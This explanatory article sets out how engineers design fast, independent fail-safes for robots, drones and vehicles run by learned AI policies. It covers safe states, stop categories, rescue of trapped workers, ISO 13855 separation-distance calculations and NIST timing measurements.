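# Fast fail-safes and physical boundaries for robots and vehicles run by AI

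## Why a machine run by AI needs a fast, separate way to be stopped

A growing number of robots, road vehicles and drones take their commands from a learned policy, a trained model that turns sensor readings and instructions into movement. A fail-safe brings such a machine to a safe state, one in which the remaining risk is acceptable, after a fault, an intrusion or a loss of signal. For an industrial arm, that usually means standing still with the brakes on. Engineers build fail-safes from sensors, controllers and switches that work even if the learned policy fails, largely because the machine may need to stop quickly.

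Engineers who follow ISO 13855, the international standard for placing protective equipment around machines, must assume that a body walks at 1.6 m/s and a hand reaches at 2 m/s (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*). At these speeds, a person walks 0.8 metres in half a second, and a hand crosses the last 30 centimetres to a moving gripper in 0.15 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 6.9 metres in half a second.

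Suppose a human supervisor needs two seconds to notice a danger, decide what to do and press a button. Someone watching several machines may well need longer. In two seconds the walker covers 3.2 metres and the car almost 28, and the machine has not yet begun to brake. Approval in advance does not solve this either, because a colleague can step into an empty aisle a second after the supervisor approves a trip down it. Human supervision suits decisions that can wait, such as whether the robot should start a job or resume after a stop.

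### How a learned policy moves a machine

A learned policy runs in a loop of observing, inferring and commanding. *VoxelSBFL* (2026), a paper on predicting robot failures, describes this loop for a vision-language-action model, a type of learned policy that combines camera images with an instruction in ordinary language. Cameras record the scene while other sensors measure the position of the robot's body. From these readings and the instruction, the model computes a short series of movements called an action chunk. Depending on the robot, a chunk may contain target joint angles, a hand position or a command to close the gripper. A low-level controller turns the chunk into joint movement, the cameras record the result, and the loop starts again.

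Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics, that a robot's body and surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so a target can be out of date before the arm reaches it. Some systems make use of the delay by computing the next actions while the robot is still executing the current ones, but designers must then decide when a new observation should replace movements already under way. If a chunk of planned movements covers half a second and the robot executes it to the end, the last movements are based on an image at least half a second old, and a walking person moves 0.8 metres in that half second.

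Older industrial robots are also too fast for people to interrupt, but people can predict more of the ways they will fail than they can with a learned policy. A conventional robot repeats a program, and OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, notes in its technical manual that the motion is predictable if the workpiece and surroundings stay constant. A programmer can watch the whole task at full speed before production starts. OSHA also warns against relying too much on this predictability, because complex programs include rare movements that catch workers by surprise. Still, the program is finite, so an engineer can go through it step by step and consider what happens if a sensor fails or a part is missing.

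A learned policy's commands depend on what the cameras record and how someone phrases the instruction. A skill that works under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes, and Gao and colleagues add that several of these can change at once. They give the example of a robot that has to wash a cup and closes its gripper without securing it. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late, and no one can tell which from the missed grasp alone. One failure of perception can also cascade through a long sequence of actions, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of threats and defences.

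One response is to train the policy to be cautious. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) argues that a model should learn to recognise risks because a finite set of handwritten rules cannot cover the real world. Its example is Gemini Robotics, a Google model whose developers gave it extra training on safety data. This seems worth doing, and it should reduce how often other safeguards have to intervene. But the trained caution is part of the same network that makes the errors, and it depends on the same cameras. Another response is to filter the language of instructions, but Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms* that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, because a text filter does not test the movement against the machine's mechanics or surroundings.

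Engineers can design a separate fail-safe without predicting the AI policy's mistakes. A sensor at the edge of the work area triggers a stop when a person's leg crosses it, whether the arm is moving because of a misread instruction, a stale image or a software bug. The engineer needs to know where the machine can hurt someone and how soon, which depends on its reach, speed and mass. One example in OSHA's glossary is the limiting device, which stops all robot motion at the edge of a set space and is independent of the control program. Someone still has to identify each hazard and choose a protection that fits it.

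### Detection, decision and reaction

In engineering, a safety function is a complete chain of protection against one defined risk. *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a handbook on machine controls from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), divides every safety function into detection by a sensor, decision by logic that processes the signal, and reaction by an actuator that switches.

A light curtain, for example, stops a robot arm. It has two posts with a row of light beams between them, set across the open side of the robot's work area.

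1. Detection: someone steps through and interrupts a beam, and the curtain's output signal changes.
2. Decision: a safety controller, an industrial computer made for protective tasks, reads the change and issues a stop command.
3. Reaction: contactors, which are heavy-duty switches in the motor supply, cut the power, and the brakes bring the arm to rest.

The arm stays still even when the person steps back out. It can move again only after an operator has cleared the area and acknowledged the stop by hand.

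Ding and colleagues at Siemens give times for each stage of such a chain. Their light curtain guards a small humanoid robot, so the last three rows of the table differ from those for a wired arm, but the first three would be much the same.

| Part of the chain | Stage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Detection | Input module of the safety controller | 4–10 ms |
| Decision | Program cycle of the safety controller | 15–40 ms |
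| Reaction | Wireless transmission to the robot | 30–39 ms |
| Reaction | Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms |
| Reaction | Mechanical stop | 300–1,000 ms |

The response time, from the triggering event to the start of braking, is between 65 and 120 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 10 to 19 centimetres in that time. The stopping time, from the start of braking to standstill, is several times longer. These figures come from one demonstration cell and assume that the radio link works normally. If messages stop arriving, up to 192 milliseconds can pass before a watchdog, a timer that waits for an expected signal, triggers the stop.

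A light curtain can't stop debris, so a machine that can throw it needs a solid guard instead, according to DGUV's handbook. Because different risks need different protection, one machine can need several safety functions. In a fence with five doors, each door counts as a separate safety function, on the assumption that a person opens only one at a time.

### Protective stops and emergency stops

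A safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically, while a person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. Both can lead to the same stop, as in the Siemens cell, where both signals go to the same safety controller. But an emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger, decides to act and can reach the button, and a worker already pinned by the arm may not be able to reach it.

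For this reason, Ding and colleagues rely on the light curtain and the layout of the cell to reduce the risk, and treat the emergency stop as a supplement, in line with EN ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops. DGUV likewise classes it as a complementary measure that is not part of a safeguard. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of company safety rules, still requires every robot cell to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. A person can press the emergency stop in response to dangers that the cell's sensors were not installed to detect, such as smoke from a motor or a load that begins to slip. But it is a poor main protection against an unpredictable policy, because it depends on a person, the slowest part of the system, to react in time.

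### What "safety-rated" means

Manufacturers build a safety-rated part to a stated reliability and have it assessed under a functional-safety standard, which covers protection that depends on a control system working correctly. An ordinary part may work very well, but nobody has established how often it fails dangerously or whether it would detect its own failure.

The Siemens cell contains both kinds. The light curtain and the safety controller are safety-rated components. The robot also has a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and stops by itself in front of obstacles. Ding and colleagues left this function out of their safety argument because they had not established its reliability, its ability to detect faults or its independence from the rest of the robot. They also left out the robot's onboard computer, which is ordinary commercial hardware and runs both the software that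 receives the stop command and the policy that keeps the robot balanced. They can use established methods to evaluate only the part of the chain before that computer.

Engineers describe the reliability of a safety function with two measures, performance level and PFHd. The performance level is a grade from a to e, with e the highest, under the machine-control standard ISO 13849-1. Engineers determine the required level from how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. PFHd is the average probability per hour that the function fails dangerously, leaving people unprotected. Level e corresponds to a PFHd below one in ten million, or less than one dangerous failure in about 1,140 years of continuous running.

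These failure rates are far lower than the error rates familiar in machine learning. If people approach a robot ten times an hour and its camera system misses one approach in a thousand, it misses someone every hundred hours on average. The comparison is rough, because PFHd covers failures of the safety function, not mistakes made by a working detector. But the gap of five orders of magnitude explains why engineers do not simply use the policy's own cameras as a safety function.

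### From fenced robots to general models

For decades, the typical industrial robot worked behind a fence, and safety engineers concentrated on hardware failures and software faults, which are covered by the general standard IEC 61508 and, for robots, by ISO 10218. Then manufacturers began to sell robots that share space with people. According to the trade magazine ISHN, the 2012 US robot standard defined a collaborative robot as one designed for direct interaction with a human in a defined workspace, and set out four types of collaborative operation. In 2016, the specification ISO/TS 15066 set limits on the force and pressure of contact between a robot and a person's body. Other robots became mobile. OSHA describes machines that find their own way through a workplace, some with an arm on top, and driverless industrial trucks now have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. Most recently, developers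 have begun to control robots with general AI models. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* dates this change to RT-2, a 2023 Google DeepMind model that was trained on both web data and robot demonstrations and produces movements in the same form as words. Feng and colleagues regard this history as cumulative, so a robot with a learned policy still needs the protections developed in the earlier stages. ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025, but a year later Ding and colleagues found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids.

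### The order of the work

Engineers first choose the safe state the machine must reach when it is stopped, because the other steps depend on it. An arm can lose power at once or brake first, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over. Engineers then calculate how long the machine takes to reach the safe state. That time determines the boundary, meaning how far people must be from the hazard or how far a drone must stay from the edge of its permitted area. Next, they design the machine to move only while it keeps receiving a signal, so that a cut cable or a dead radio puts it in the safe state. They also add checks between the learned policy and the motors that can block or change a bad command before it reaches the motors. Finally, they show that the design works through calculation, tests with deliberate faults and certification. If the tests show a longer stopping time than the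 calculation assumed, the engineers have to move the boundary.

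## Choosing the safe state

Before building any protection, a designer decides what the machine should do when it has to break off its task. For many machines, the safe choice is to cut power and stand still, but a drone in the air would fall, and an arm that stands still can keep a person pinned against a wall. The decision depends on what gravity does to the machine and its load once the motors stop, and on where people may be at that moment.

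### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power. According to Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, a category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the machine under power, then cuts the power once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop brakes the same way but leaves the power on. The category numbers identify the stopping method and are not a safety ranking.

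Engineers call a category 0 stop uncontrolled because the controller no longer steers the movement. According to *Glossaries*, from a robot-arm manual on ManualsLib, each joint of an arm may brake as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path. An arm reaching around a pillar could swing into it. An axis without a brake coasts, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* tells users to keep everyone out of the area until the movement has ended. Category 0 doesn't need software to calculate a braking movement, so it is the natural choice when the controller itself is faulty.

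In a category 1 stop the arm keeps to its path. Drives can perform this stop in two ways, SS1-r and SS1-t, and SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* assigns both to category 1. SS1-r monitors the deceleration and cuts the power early if the machine does not slow down as it should. SS1-t cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has slowed down. If the delay is one second and the controller fails to brake an arm moving at 1 m/s, the arm travels one metre before it loses power, and the designer has to allow for that distance.

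A learned policy complicates a category 1 stop. A conventional robot brakes along its programmed path, but a learned policy's path is the current action chunk, which may be the faulty command that caused the stop. The low-level controller, not the policy, should issue the braking commands. It can slow the arm along the rest of the chunk or brake each joint separately as hard as possible. Following the chunk avoids obstacles only if the chunk itself does, so braking each joint separately is probably better when a safety check has just rejected the chunk.

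Category 2 suits short interruptions, such as a person walking through the robot's area. The motors hold the arm in place, and work resumes a moment later. But the motors still have power, so a software error can make them move the arm again. The EU's Machinery Regulation therefore requires the control system to monitor and maintain any stop that leaves the power on. *Safety of machinery* (2006), a since-withdrawn edition of ISO's emergency-stop standard, allowed only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

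### Machines that are safe without power, and machines that are not

Designers can find out which kind of machine they have by supposing that every power source fails at once and asking what would fall, roll or let go.

| Machine | What a power cut does | Better state |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with spring-applied brakes | The brakes close and the arm holds its position | Standing still, brakes on, power off |
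| Gripper holding a heavy part | A vacuum gripper drops the part; a self-locking gripper keeps it | Holding the part until the arm has set it down |
| Wheeled robot on a ramp | It rolls downhill unless it has a brake that closes without power | Standing still with a mechanical parking brake on |
| Multirotor drone in flight | It falls | Landing under power on clear ground, then motors off |

An arm with spring-applied brakes is safe without power if the brakes work, because a spring presses each brake shut and an electromagnet holds it open only while current flows. If an arm slides towards the ground after someone switches it off, the brake system is faulty and needs service, according to Universal Robots' *Clearing the Brake System Error*. Cutting the electricity does not remove every source of energy. OSHA's *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety* warns of energy stored in a robot's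 power system, and rates electric robots as safer and faster to stop in an emergency than pneumatic or hydraulic ones.

Manufacturers disagree about whether a gripper should hold its load when the power fails. The gripper of ABB's IRB 14000, a small two-armed robot for work beside people, "is not designed to retain work pieces in case of power loss", according to ManualsLib's *Safety risks related to tools/work pieces*. According to Hyundai Robotics' *Gripper*, a gripper should keep hold of its load even when the electricity or air supply fails. Vacuum grippers leave little time to react. A user in *Loosing payload*, a thread on the Universal Robots forum, says they lose the load less than a second after a power failure and almost at once after an air failure, unless the gripper has a reserve tank, though a forum post is weak evidence. A part dropped from 1.2 metres hits the floor half a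 second later at almost 5 m/s.

The Machinery Regulation is closer to Hyundai's rule, since it does not allow a power failure to make a held piece fall. ABB's choice is still defensible for light parts, because people can force its gripper open by hand if it has closed on a finger. For a 10 kg casting, the better design is a gripper that locks mechanically and has a separate manual release.

On a ramp that rises one metre in twelve, a robot with free-running wheels accelerates at about 0.8 m/s², if rolling resistance is small. After two seconds it has rolled 1.6 metres and is moving at walking speed. Motors can hold the robot on the ramp, but only while the battery lasts. A brake that closes by spring force holds it without battery power, and the Machinery Regulation requires such a parking device on self-propelled machinery where safety depends on it.

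A brake cannot hold a drone in the air when it loses power. A multirotor that loses power at 30 metres reaches the ground in about 2.5 seconds and hits it at about 24 m/s (87 km/h), ignoring air resistance. To reach a safe state, it has to land under control, so the designer has to protect the systems it needs to do so. A descent from 30 metres at 3 m/s takes ten seconds, and the battery, motors and flight controller must all keep working throughout. A walking humanoid has a similar problem because it needs power to keep its balance.

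### Exits for unfinished actions

A machine that is safe when it stands still may be dangerous when it stops halfway through an action. Gao and colleagues note that a failure can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan, so it needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get help. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, borrows a term from computing to make the point that physical actions are not atomic. A bank transfer is atomic because it either completes or does not happen, whereas a robot can stop after it has lifted a beam off one support and before it reaches the next.

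Gill-Lakhowal proposes an approved exit, meaning that the people responsible for the machine agree in advance on how it should respond to a stop. Some exits may already exist. PackML, a set of standard operating states for packaging machines, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, both define ways to hold or abort a process, and many valves have a spring that returns them to a set position. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to verify that these existing exits cover the robot's actions.

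To write the exits, the designer divides the task into phases, starting a new one wherever the effect of a stop changes. For each phase, the designer works out what happens if the machine freezes and if it loses power, then specifies the permitted movement, its maximum speed and duration, and a fallback if the movement fails. The exit should be a short, fixed movement that an engineer can test in advance, not one that the learned policy generates during the emergency.

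The right safe state also depends on why the robot is stopping. Gill-Lakhowal separates withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. If an operator withdraws permission while the robot is working normally, the robot may have several seconds to set its load down. If a joint sensor has failed, even a short exit movement may go wrong, so cutting the power may be better.

### A robot that pours hot water

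Carrying hot liquid to a table is an ordinary task, but it becomes hazardous near a person's hand, as an Electronics For You article on robot safety points out. Suppose a robot arm behind a counter lifts a kettle, fills a cup and hands it to a customer.

| Phase | What happens if the arm freezes | Approved exit |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for the kettle | Nothing spills or falls | Brake, then cut the power |
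| Carrying the kettle | Water may slop out if the arm brakes hard | Brake smoothly, keep the kettle level and keep the grip |
| Pouring | Water keeps running and the cup overflows | Turn the spout up, then stand still |
| Handing over the cup | The customer pulls at a cup that the gripper still holds | Stand still, and open the gripper only when the customer carries the weight |

The pouring phase shows why an immediate freeze is wrong. If water runs at 50 millilitres per second and the cup has room for another 100, the cup overflows two seconds after the arm stops. Turning the wrist back takes perhaps half a second and releases at most 25 more millilitres. The rest of the arm can stay where it is. Turning the wrist back also works wherever the customer's hands are, so the safety function does not need to locate them first.

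In the carrying phase, stopping the arm in a shorter distance makes a spill more likely. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs 12.5 centimetres to stop if it slows at 1 m/s². At 5 m/s² it needs only 2.5 centimetres, but the water may spill over the rim. A lid that stays shut during transport lets the arm brake hard, and a lower carrying speed shortens both stopping distances.

The control system also has to determine which phase the robot is in. A learned policy may not report this reliably, but sensors in the wrist and gripper can detect it. If the gripper carries the weight of a kettle and the wrist has tilted beyond a set angle, the robot is pouring, whatever phase the policy reports. If the power fails during the pour, the wrist cannot turn back, but a spring-closed valve in the spout would stop the flow without moving the arm.

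When a robot passes a heavy load to a person, the load can fall on the person's feet if the gripper opens at the first touch. If the gripper never opens, the person may strain against a locked arm. A force sensor can show when the weight has moved to the person's hands, but a brief tug can produce a similar reading, so the gripper should open only after the reading has stayed steady.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing such plans by withdrawing permission at random points in the task and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. Random timing can cover moments between phases, such as when the kettle has begun to tilt but the wrist angle is still below the limit.

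### Stopping, slowing or retreating

A full stop is the easiest response to verify. The machine needs no new route, and people nearby can see what it is doing. But the machine stays where it stopped, which can create a new hazard. For example, a delivery robot that stops in a fire door to avoid hitting someone blocks the exit for everyone else.

Slowing down lets a machine keep working and reduces the harm from any contact, because at half speed it has a quarter of the kinetic energy. It also means fewer nuisance stops (stops when there was no danger), so people are less likely to bypass the protection. But slowing down only helps if the lower speed is harmless or the machine can still stop in time, since even a slow arm can crush a hand against a table.

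Retreating is better when the machine's position is the hazard, as when an arm is pressing on someone or a robot is blocking an exit. The Machinery Regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary. It also allows a remote supervisor to order an autonomous mobile machine to a safe position, but only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area and its protective devices are working. Retreating has its own risks because the machine has to move. Someone may have stepped in behind it, and the fault that caused the stop may also affect the retreat.

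Alexander Robey, a researcher quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, argues that shutting down at preset limits was often enough when engineers could anticipate most risks, but that robots run by AI need a more layered approach. His argument supports adding safeguards before the final stop more than it supports making that stop more elaborate, since every extra movement needs power, working sensors and its own tests. A full stop is still the sensible default for most arms and indoor robots, with a retreat only in phases of operation where the designer can show that standing still is worse. Road vehicles often need to move to a safer place by default, because a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new danger.

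Minor incidents often reveal a wrong choice of safe state before anyone gets hurt. Parts on the floor after a power cut suggest that the gripper needs power to hold them. If workers regularly push stopped robots out of doorways, the robots need to move out of the way before they stop.

### Freeing a trapped person

A robot that has stopped moving is still unsafe if its drive keeps pressing on someone. The *Fatal Accident Summary Report* from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, describes a hydraulic robot at a die-casting company that pinned an operator between its rear end and a steel safety pole in July 1984. The robot stalled against his chest and kept pushing. A colleague found him after hearing an air hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Co-workers struggled with the robot's hand-held controller, then fetched one from another robot, which the director of manufacturing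 used to free him. The operator died five days later.

Cutting the power stops the motors from pushing, but the brakes then lock the arm in place, and the person may still be stuck. ABB's *Emergency safety information* sets out how to release someone:

1. Press any emergency stop.
2. Check that the weight of the arm will not press harder on the person when a brake opens.
3. Find the brake-release buttons, which sit behind a protective plate on the robot or its controller.
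4. Hold down the button for one joint and move the arm away. The brake closes again when the rescuer lets go.
5. Get medical help, and keep everyone else out of the cell.

Only small robots are light enough to move by hand. A larger one may need an overhead crane, which has to be ready before anyone releases a brake. The brake-release buttons also need electricity from the controller or an external supply, according to ManualsLib's *Emergency safety information*, so a site that may lose all power needs a separate supply for them.

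Some smaller arms need no release button. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* tells rescuers to push or pull the arm hard, because a friction clutch in each joint brake gives way under high force. The company reserves this for emergencies and urgent service. A robot arm that carries passengers may stop with people aboard who cannot climb down. BEC Robotics requires at least two trained people to be available whenever such a robot is running and to practise the rescue often. In a rescue, they first test each brake with a very short press of the release button to see how the arm will move, then open the brake for longer.

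## Calculating how fast the fail-safe must act

After choosing the safe state, a designer works out how long the machine may take to reach it. The permitted time depends on how fast the machine and any nearby people move, how much space separates them and how hard the machine can brake. A fixed limit such as 100 milliseconds would not suit every machine, because in that time a gripper moving at 5 cm/s travels half a centimetre, while a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

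### From distance to time

A machine that has to stop for something in its path needs a distance of

d = v·τ + v²/(2a) + margin

where v is its speed, τ (the Greek letter tau) is its response time and a is its deceleration under braking.

During the response time the machine still moves at full speed, so it covers v·τ. A delivery robot at 1.5 m/s with a response time of 0.2 seconds travels 0.3 metres before its brakes act. Slowing from v to zero at a constant rate a then takes v/a seconds. The average speed over that time is v/2, so the braking distance is v/2 times v/a, or v²/(2a). Braking at 2 m/s², the robot stops in 0.75 seconds and 0.56 metres. The margin covers errors that the other terms leave out, such as a sensor that overestimates the distance to an obstacle. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 1.06 metres in all.

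Often the designer knows how much free distance there is and needs to find the time. Rearranging the formula gives the longest permitted response time:

τ = (free distance − margin − v²/(2a)) / v

The values in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer varies.

| Machine | Speed | Deceleration | Free distance | Margin | Longest response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm moving towards a fixture | 1.0 m/s | 5 m/s² | 0.30 m | 0.05 m | 0.15 s |
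| Indoor delivery robot | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m | 0.2 m | 0.49 s |
| Drone approaching its boundary | 10 m/s | 4 m/s² | 20 m | 3 m | 0.45 s |
| Car approaching a stationary obstacle | 13.9 m/s | 7 m/s² | 25 m | 1 m | 0.74 s |

The car moves almost 14 times as fast as the arm, but it can take five times as long to respond because it has far more room to stop. At 70 km/h, though, the car would need 27 metres just to brake, so no response time would be short enough. The designer would have to lower the speed, detect obstacles from further away or fit better brakes.

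### The ISO 13855 formula

The stopping-distance formula assumes that the obstacle stands still. Around a fixed machine, it is the person who approaches, and the machine must be safe before they arrive. ISO 13855 gives the separation distance for this case:

S = K·T + DDS + Z

S is the shortest distance between the sensor's detection zone and the hazard. K is the speed of the approaching person. T is the time from when the sensor reacts until the danger has ended, so it includes both the response time and the stopping time. ISO notes that the danger can end before all movement does, for example if the remaining movement is harmless.

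K is 2,000 mm/s for a hand and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, if the calculation with 2,000 mm/s gives more than 500 mm, the designer may repeat it with 1,600 mm/s, since a person has to walk to cover a longer distance. The second result must still be at least 500 mm. S can never be less than 100 mm.

DDS, the reaching distance, is how far a part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. A hand can slip between the beams of a light curtain, or someone may reach over the top or under the bottom. The designer calculates the distance for each route and uses the largest.

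Z is extra distance added for the particular sensor and machine. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide to sensors that monitor a volume of space, lists the allowances Z can include. The designer adds distance for errors in the measured position of the person or machine, and for false readings caused by a reflector near the sensor. Vehicles and other moving machines may need more for low ground clearance and for brakes that lose force. Volumetric sensors need a further allowance because they may not detect a body part reliably until it is completely inside the zone.

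The two approach speeds come partly from old studies of people feeding presses by hand. To check them, DGUV's research institute had 20 people assemble parts on a real turntable beside a virtual robot. The researchers tracked each person's movements over 40 work cycles, and the results supported both values. But the participants were doing a routine task. The ISO standard does not cover running, jumping or falling, or anyone under 14. Someone running at 4 m/s covers 1.6 metres in 0.4 seconds, so where people run or children are present, the designer needs a higher K or a solid barrier.

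### A worked light-curtain cell

Suppose a light curtain guards a fixed arm, and T is 0.4 seconds. At walking speed, K·T is 640 mm. The curtain has to be farther from the arm than that, because a hand can reach some distance between the beams before it is detected.

The reaching distance depends on the smallest object that the curtain detects reliably. DGUV gives the rules from the current edition. For sizes above 40 mm and up to 55 mm, the distance in millimetres is 12 × (size − 40) + 208, because the curtain should detect the arm by the elbow. Above 55 mm and up to 120 mm it is 850 mm, the length of an outstretched arm. For a curtain that detects 50 mm objects, the calculation runs as follows:

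1. The reaching distance is 12 × 10 + 208 = 328 mm.
2. With K at 2,000 mm/s, S is 800 + 328 = 1,128 mm.
3. This exceeds 500 mm, so the designer may use 1,600 mm/s instead, and S becomes 640 + 328 = 968 mm.

Z is zero in this example, assuming the curtain and the arm's base are both fixed and the manufacturer specifies no other supplement. The curtain must also be tall enough and close enough to the floor that reaching over or under it adds no more than 328 mm. If a standard for the specific type of machine sets its own distance, that distance applies instead.

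With a curtain that detects only objects 70 mm or larger, S would be 1,490 mm, which is 522 mm longer. Buying a finer curtain is far easier than making up that distance by stopping faster, because the designer would have to cut T by 0.33 seconds, leaving 0.07 seconds for detection, decision and braking together.

DGUV reaches a similar result for a camera system above a robot, with T at 0.3 seconds and a position error of 50 mm. S is 1,580 mm if the system detects only objects of 200 mm or more, 1,450 mm at 70 mm and 973 mm at 55 mm. Improving detection from 200 to 70 mm shortens S by only 130 mm, because the whole arm can still reach through undetected. Going from 70 to 55 mm shortens it by another 477 mm, about as much as if the robot stopped instantly.

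### What changed from the 2010 edition

ISO 13855 began as the European standard EN 999 in 1998. Its second edition appeared in 2010 and its third on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *Expert interview on the new ISO 13855:2024 standard* (2025). The 2010 formula, S = K·T + C, used a single term, C, for how far a body part could intrude. The new edition separates the reaching distance from the supplement Z, so designers must explicitly account for measurement errors and worn brakes. It also renames the "minimum distance" the "separation distance".

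Some of the new rules allow a shorter distance and others require a longer one. The separate rule for sensors that detect objects between 40 and 55 mm, which saves so much space in the light-curtain cell, was not in the 2010 edition. Two-hand controls have two buttons that the operator must hold down together, which keeps both hands away from the machine. For those without a cover, the supplement rises from 250 to 550 mm, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards*, an article based on the draft.

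The maximum gap under a detection zone has also fallen, from 300 mm in the 2010 edition to 200 mm for sensors that only detect whole bodies. An industrial site may still use 300 mm, but only if its risk assessment supports it. In a test that DGUV describes, 41 of 43 school pupils aged 14 or over crawled under a zone 300 mm above the floor, but only one managed it at 200 mm.

For mobile machines, the third edition adds a distance to allow for the hazard moving towards the person. Pilz gives the formula S = K·T + DDS + SM + Z, where SM is how far the machine travels before it stops. If the machine drives at a constant speed and then brakes evenly, SM equals v·τ + v²/(2a), which is the stopping distance without its margin.

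### When the robot and the person both move

Speed and separation monitoring, in which a robot slows or stops according to its measured distance from people, uses the same reasoning. ISO published the method in 2016 in the specification ISO/TS 15066. Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, explain how to apply it with sensors outside the robot that observe the cell. The content of the specification is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for robot cells, as IBF Solutions reports. The formula is

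S = vh·(Tr + Ts) + vr·Tr + B + C + Zd + Zr

where vh is the speed of the person, vr the speed of the robot, Tr the response time and Ts the stopping time. B is the robot's braking distance. C is how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Zd and Zr allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s are heading towards each other. The response time is 0.15 seconds, the stopping time is 0.35 seconds, and the three allowances add up to 0.2 metres.

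| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person, until the robot stands still | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.35) | 0.800 m |
| Robot, before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.150 m |
| Robot, while it brakes evenly | 1.0 × 0.35 / 2 | 0.175 m |
| Allowances | | 0.200 m |
| Total | | 1.325 m |

The robot must begin its stop when the person is about 1.33 metres away. The person, who keeps walking while the robot brakes, covers more than half of this distance.

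Now suppose the engineers send the sensor data to a remote computer that decides whether to stop the robot, and this adds 0.3 seconds. The person and robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s during the delay, so the required separation grows by 0.78 metres to 2.11 metres. The area around a single point in which a person triggers a stop grows from 5.5 to 13.9 square metres.

The designer can avoid this by keeping the stop chain local, even if the learned policy runs on a remote computer. The policy's delay then has no effect on S. *Human-centric digital twins in industry 5.0*, a review of computer models that mirror a workplace, recommends the same division.

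Designers can also use the formula to find the highest permitted speed at each distance. Many robots that work near people run at one constant speed, low enough for the most dangerous situation in the workplace, which makes every work cycle longer, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. A robot that can speed up when people are far away loses less time. This table uses the same brakes and allowances as the example and assumes the person is walking towards the robot.

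| Distance to the person | Highest speed, response time 0.15 s | Highest speed, response time 0.45 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m | 0.34 m/s | Must stand still |
| 1.00 m | 0.68 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| 1.33 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| 2.11 m | 1.66 m/s | 1.00 m/s |

At a distance of one metre, the extra 0.3 seconds reduces a useful working speed to a crawl.

A learned policy may be speeding the robot up when the person appears. If the robot in the example accelerates at 2 m/s² during the response time, it reaches 1.3 m/s before it starts to brake. It then takes longer to stop and the person walks further in that time, so the required distance rises from 1.33 to 1.64 metres. The calculation should therefore start from the highest speed the robot can reach before the brakes act.

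### Measured delays at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested the method in 2011, while ISO was still drafting the specification. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a seven-axis robot hanging from an overhead rail, with two laser scanners facing each other about 40 centimetres above the floor. Software grouped the scanners' readings into legs, and the legs into people. It represented each person as a circle and the robot as four circles, and sent a stop command when the distance between a person and any part of the robot fell below S.

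To measure the delays, the researchers first ran the robot past a beam sensor that reacts in 0.3 milliseconds, so nearly all the delay came from the robot. They recorded where it stopped at speeds up to 2 m/s. The distance covered before braking, v·τ, grows in proportion to speed, while the braking distance, v²/(2a), grows with its square, so fitting a curve to the stopping positions gave the reaction time and the deceleration separately. They then repeated the runs with the laser scanners and divided the extra distance the robot travelled by its speed to get the time the scanners and their software needed to detect a person.

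| Quantity | Fitted value | Allowance at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by scanners and software | 0.251 s | +0.018 s |
| Robot's reaction to the stop signal | 0.113 s | +0.019 s |
| Deceleration | 5.0 m/s² | −0.45 m/s² |

With the allowances, the two delays add up to 0.40 seconds, and the researchers used 0.41 in their tests. They had not tried to speed up the data links and considered the delays too long for real use. Ding and colleagues' light-curtain chain takes only 0.065 to 0.120 seconds before braking starts, although a curtain has a much simpler task than software that tracks people.

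In the validation tests, the researchers pushed a mannequin on wheels towards the moving robot while infrared cameras recorded the positions of both. A trial failed if the robot was still moving when the mannequin's centre came within 1.15 metres of the gripper. This distance allowed for the sizes of the person and the robot and for errors in their positions. The robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, but not at 2.0 m/s.

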